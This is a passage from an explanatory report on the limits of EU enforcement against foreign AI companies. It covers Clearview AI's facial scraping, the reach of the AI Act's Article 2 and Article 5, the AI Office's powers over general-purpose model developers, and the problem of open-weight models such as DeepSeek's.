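| Personal liability | Clearview's managers | No known fine or charge | Managers can stay at home |

Companies changed fastest when regulators restricted their access to users. The company loses business at once, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for an appeal or find a bank account. Regulators also need less help from abroad, because internet providers, app stores and customers are all present in the country.

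In February 2020, Apple disabled Clearview's iPhone app for breaking Apple's rules on distribution. Police could still use the service in a web browser, so this was a nuisance at most.

Card companies can put pressure on businesses outside AI. In December 2020, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on Pornhub after press reports of abuse videos on the site, and Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified users. Regulators could ask card companies to stop handling European payments to an AI company that ignored the regulators. That could hurt Luka, but it would not affect Clearview's American contracts.

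European regulators also have little leverage over Clearview through its hosting. Its servers are in Virginia, and an American hosting company has no obvious reason to drop a customer because of a Dutch order. A European regulator could do more if Clearview rented servers in Frankfurt, but the company could avoid that by switching to servers outside Europe.

Personal liability works best against people who travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. A month later Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received valid legal requests. Durov later played down the change, so it's hard to say how much the arrest achieved. French prosecutors were also investigating much more serious crimes than the one in the Austrian complaint against Clearview's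 managers.

### Does the ban on scraping faces cover Clearview?

The ban in *Article 5* of the AI Act seems to describe Clearview's business. It covers AI systems that build or enlarge face databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the web or from security cameras. Companies may not place such a system on the market, put it into service for that purpose or use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies to steps before any facial recognition. A regulator would therefore not have to show that anybody had searched for a European's face.

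But the ban binds only those whom the act covers. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2* offers three main ways to bring in a company like Clearview:

- It places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU, wherever the company is based.
- It uses an AI system and is established or located in the EU.
- It is based elsewhere, but "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

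Clearview doesn't meet the act's first condition because it sells nothing in the EU, or the second because it has no office there. The third condition is that the system's output is used in the EU. Clearview's system produces face vectors, which stay on its servers, and search results, which go to police in the United States and Latin America. Copying a Swede's photograph doesn't meet the third condition, because the photograph is input to the system.

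For Clearview, the GDPR reaches further than the AI Act, because the GDPR's monitoring test depends on where the people in the photographs are and the AI Act has no such test for companies. Lawyers often describe the AI Act as the one that reaches further, and *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls its approach "much broader". That is right for a company whose results turn up in Europe even though it didn't target anyone there.

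The mention of "affected persons" in the EU in Article 2 is only weak support for the idea that having Europeans in the database is enough for the act to apply. The article lists those who have rights or duties under the act, and people affected by AI have rights such as complaining to an authority. If their presence alone brought every foreign company under the act, the output test would be pointless.

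A better argument starts with what American police do with the results. Suppose an investigator in Virginia uses Clearview to identify a child and sends the name to police in Stockholm. The Swedish police then use something that Clearview's system helped produce. Operation Renewed Hope, in which police from more than a dozen countries worked with the Americans, shows that this could happen.

Whether that would count depends partly on whether the output must be "intended to be used" in the EU, as the preamble puts it, or whether it is enough that the output "is used" there, as in Article 2. If Clearview knew nothing about the Swedish case, it could still be covered under the article's wording, but probably not under the preamble's. The article is binding, but courts use the preamble to interpret it, and they may hesitate to apply EU law to an entire foreign database because one detective forwarded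 a name.

Clearview could also rely on two exemptions. The act doesn't apply where a system's output is used in the EU only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police under international agreements with adequate safeguards. Because the second exemption is for public authorities, Clearview would have to argue that a private supplier can share its customers' protection, as it has argued in London.

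On the most sensible reading, therefore, Clearview's present business mostly falls outside the ban. No authority is known to have used the ban against the company, and no court has ruled on the question. If Clearview sold searches to a European police force, the ban would apply, because the results would be used in the EU.

Even then, there could be a dispute over whether the customer broke the ban. The article bans the use of systems that create or expand a database, and a police officer only searches one. If Clearview's crawler, vector software and search engine count as one system, the officer is using a banned system. If they are separate systems, the officer might not be, though data protection law would still apply to the search.

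A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. Clearview is probably small enough to qualify for the lower limit, though its turnover isn't public. If it had annual turnover of €50 million, its limit would be €3.5 million, about a ninth of its Dutch fine. National authorities would normally impose the fine, and would then face the American rule that already protects Clearview from its other fines.

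### What the Commission can now do to a model developer

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, their developers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, classed under the act as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk.

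Under the EU's AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule. The representative must check the developer's documents, keep them for ten years, hand them over on request and cooperate with the authorities. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

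That duty to resign could give regulators an early warning, which Article 27 of the GDPR doesn't provide, but a resignation could also leave them with no local contact. Article 54 doesn't make the representative pay the developer's fines.

The Commission's own powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how they build on one another. The AI Office can first demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

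The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, gave the AI Office further powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's app. The AI Office replaces the national AI authorities for these products, with some exceptions, so a developer can't play one country's AI regulator off against another's. Privacy regulators still handle data protection cases.

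The AI Office can now inspect a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, but only at premises "located in the Union". It can reclaim the cost of an investigation, which may be easier to collect in America than a fine. It can also charge periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company disobeys. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the limit would be about €1.4 million a day:

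€10,000,000,000 ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1,370,000

That is almost 14 times the French daily penalty on Clearview.

The amendments postponed some other parts of the act but left the scraping ban as it was.

| Part of the AI Act | When it applies | Main enforcer | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on untargeted face scraping | Since 2 February 2025 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
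| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Office inspections and daily penalties for products built on a company's own model | Since 2 August 2026 | AI Office | Depends on the breach, plus the daily penalty |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including some facial recognition | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% |

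In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers, including fines, if those discussions fail. No formal order or fine against a model developer had become public by early December 2026.

The AI Office may also have too few staff. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The fines may also lead to a trade dispute. A US State Department official said in April 2026 that European penalties on technology companies were the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU, Reuters reported.

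### Models that anyone can download

These powers work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can block European users if the Commission orders a withdrawal. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's help and pass on copies.

These developers also have fewer duties under the act. If a model has a free and open-source licence and its weights and basic technical information are public, its developer does not need an EU representative or technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

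The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at once by the number of text fragments it learned from, and then by six. For V3, the model on which DeepSeek built its famous R1, the company reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

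This is a third of the threshold, and the extra training for R1 was small by comparison. R1, which worried several regulators in 2025, would therefore have fallen under the lighter rules unless the Commission had designated it, as it can with models below the threshold. Without a designation, a foreign developer could publish a new model like R1 under an open licence and have no representative in the EU.

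If the Commission ordered a developer to recall such a model, the developer could delete the official download and ask others to delete their copies, but it couldn't erase the copies on other people's computers. The Commission couldn't check how many were left either. The deletion orders against Clearview have a similar problem, but Clearview still controls its database, while a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them.

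Sites that offer the weights don't have the duties the act gives importers and distributors of AI systems, because those roles don't exist for general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields notes. Other EU law can still require a hosting site to deal with illegal content once somebody reports it. That gives regulators some influence over a site with an office in Europe, though users could find the same file elsewhere.

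Regulators have more power over European companies that use the downloaded model. A Paris company that builds a medical chatbot on DeepSeek's weights is responsible for that chatbot, and the authorities can easily locate the company. If it modifies the model heavily, it also takes on a model developer's duties. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* gives the usual threshold as a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most companies change a model far less than that, so they are responsible only for their own product, and there may be no one in Europe who is responsible for the underlying model.

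### Is access to the market enough?

Most large developers probably are, because they want European customers. The Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that helps them show they are complying with the AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, but it has offices and advertisers across Europe, so regulators can still enforce the law against it. A company with business in Europe can fight a fine for years, but it will rarely leave the market to avoid changing a privacy notice or documenting a model.

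On this view, Clearview is a poor guide to AI regulation because it collects Europeans' data but sells to other people, while most AI companies sell to the people the regulator wants to protect. OpenAI risked losing millions of users if it did not resolve its dispute with Italy in April 2023, whereas Clearview had only a few closed trial accounts.

Regulators may have the most power over developers that already have a commercial reason to cooperate because they want to stay in Europe. The dangerous cases may involve developers that don't need European customers, or people using a model its developer can no longer control, such as a criminal gang that has downloaded the weights and isn't seeking access to the market.

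The AI Act does not cover some of these cases, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A laboratory in California or Hangzhou could therefore train a powerful model, use it only internally and never offer it in Europe. If the model then helped someone attack the computers of a hospital in the EU, the Commission might have no sale to stop.

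Each reading is right about some companies. The first describes most of the industry and has better evidence, because regulators have already changed how OpenAI, Meta and X handle Europeans' data. But those changes mostly concerned notices, consent and the use of posts for training, and the companies could make them without serious harm to their businesses. No regulator abroad has yet made a leading developer permanently withdraw its most profitable model, so nobody knows whether the wish to keep access to the market would be enough to make one comply.
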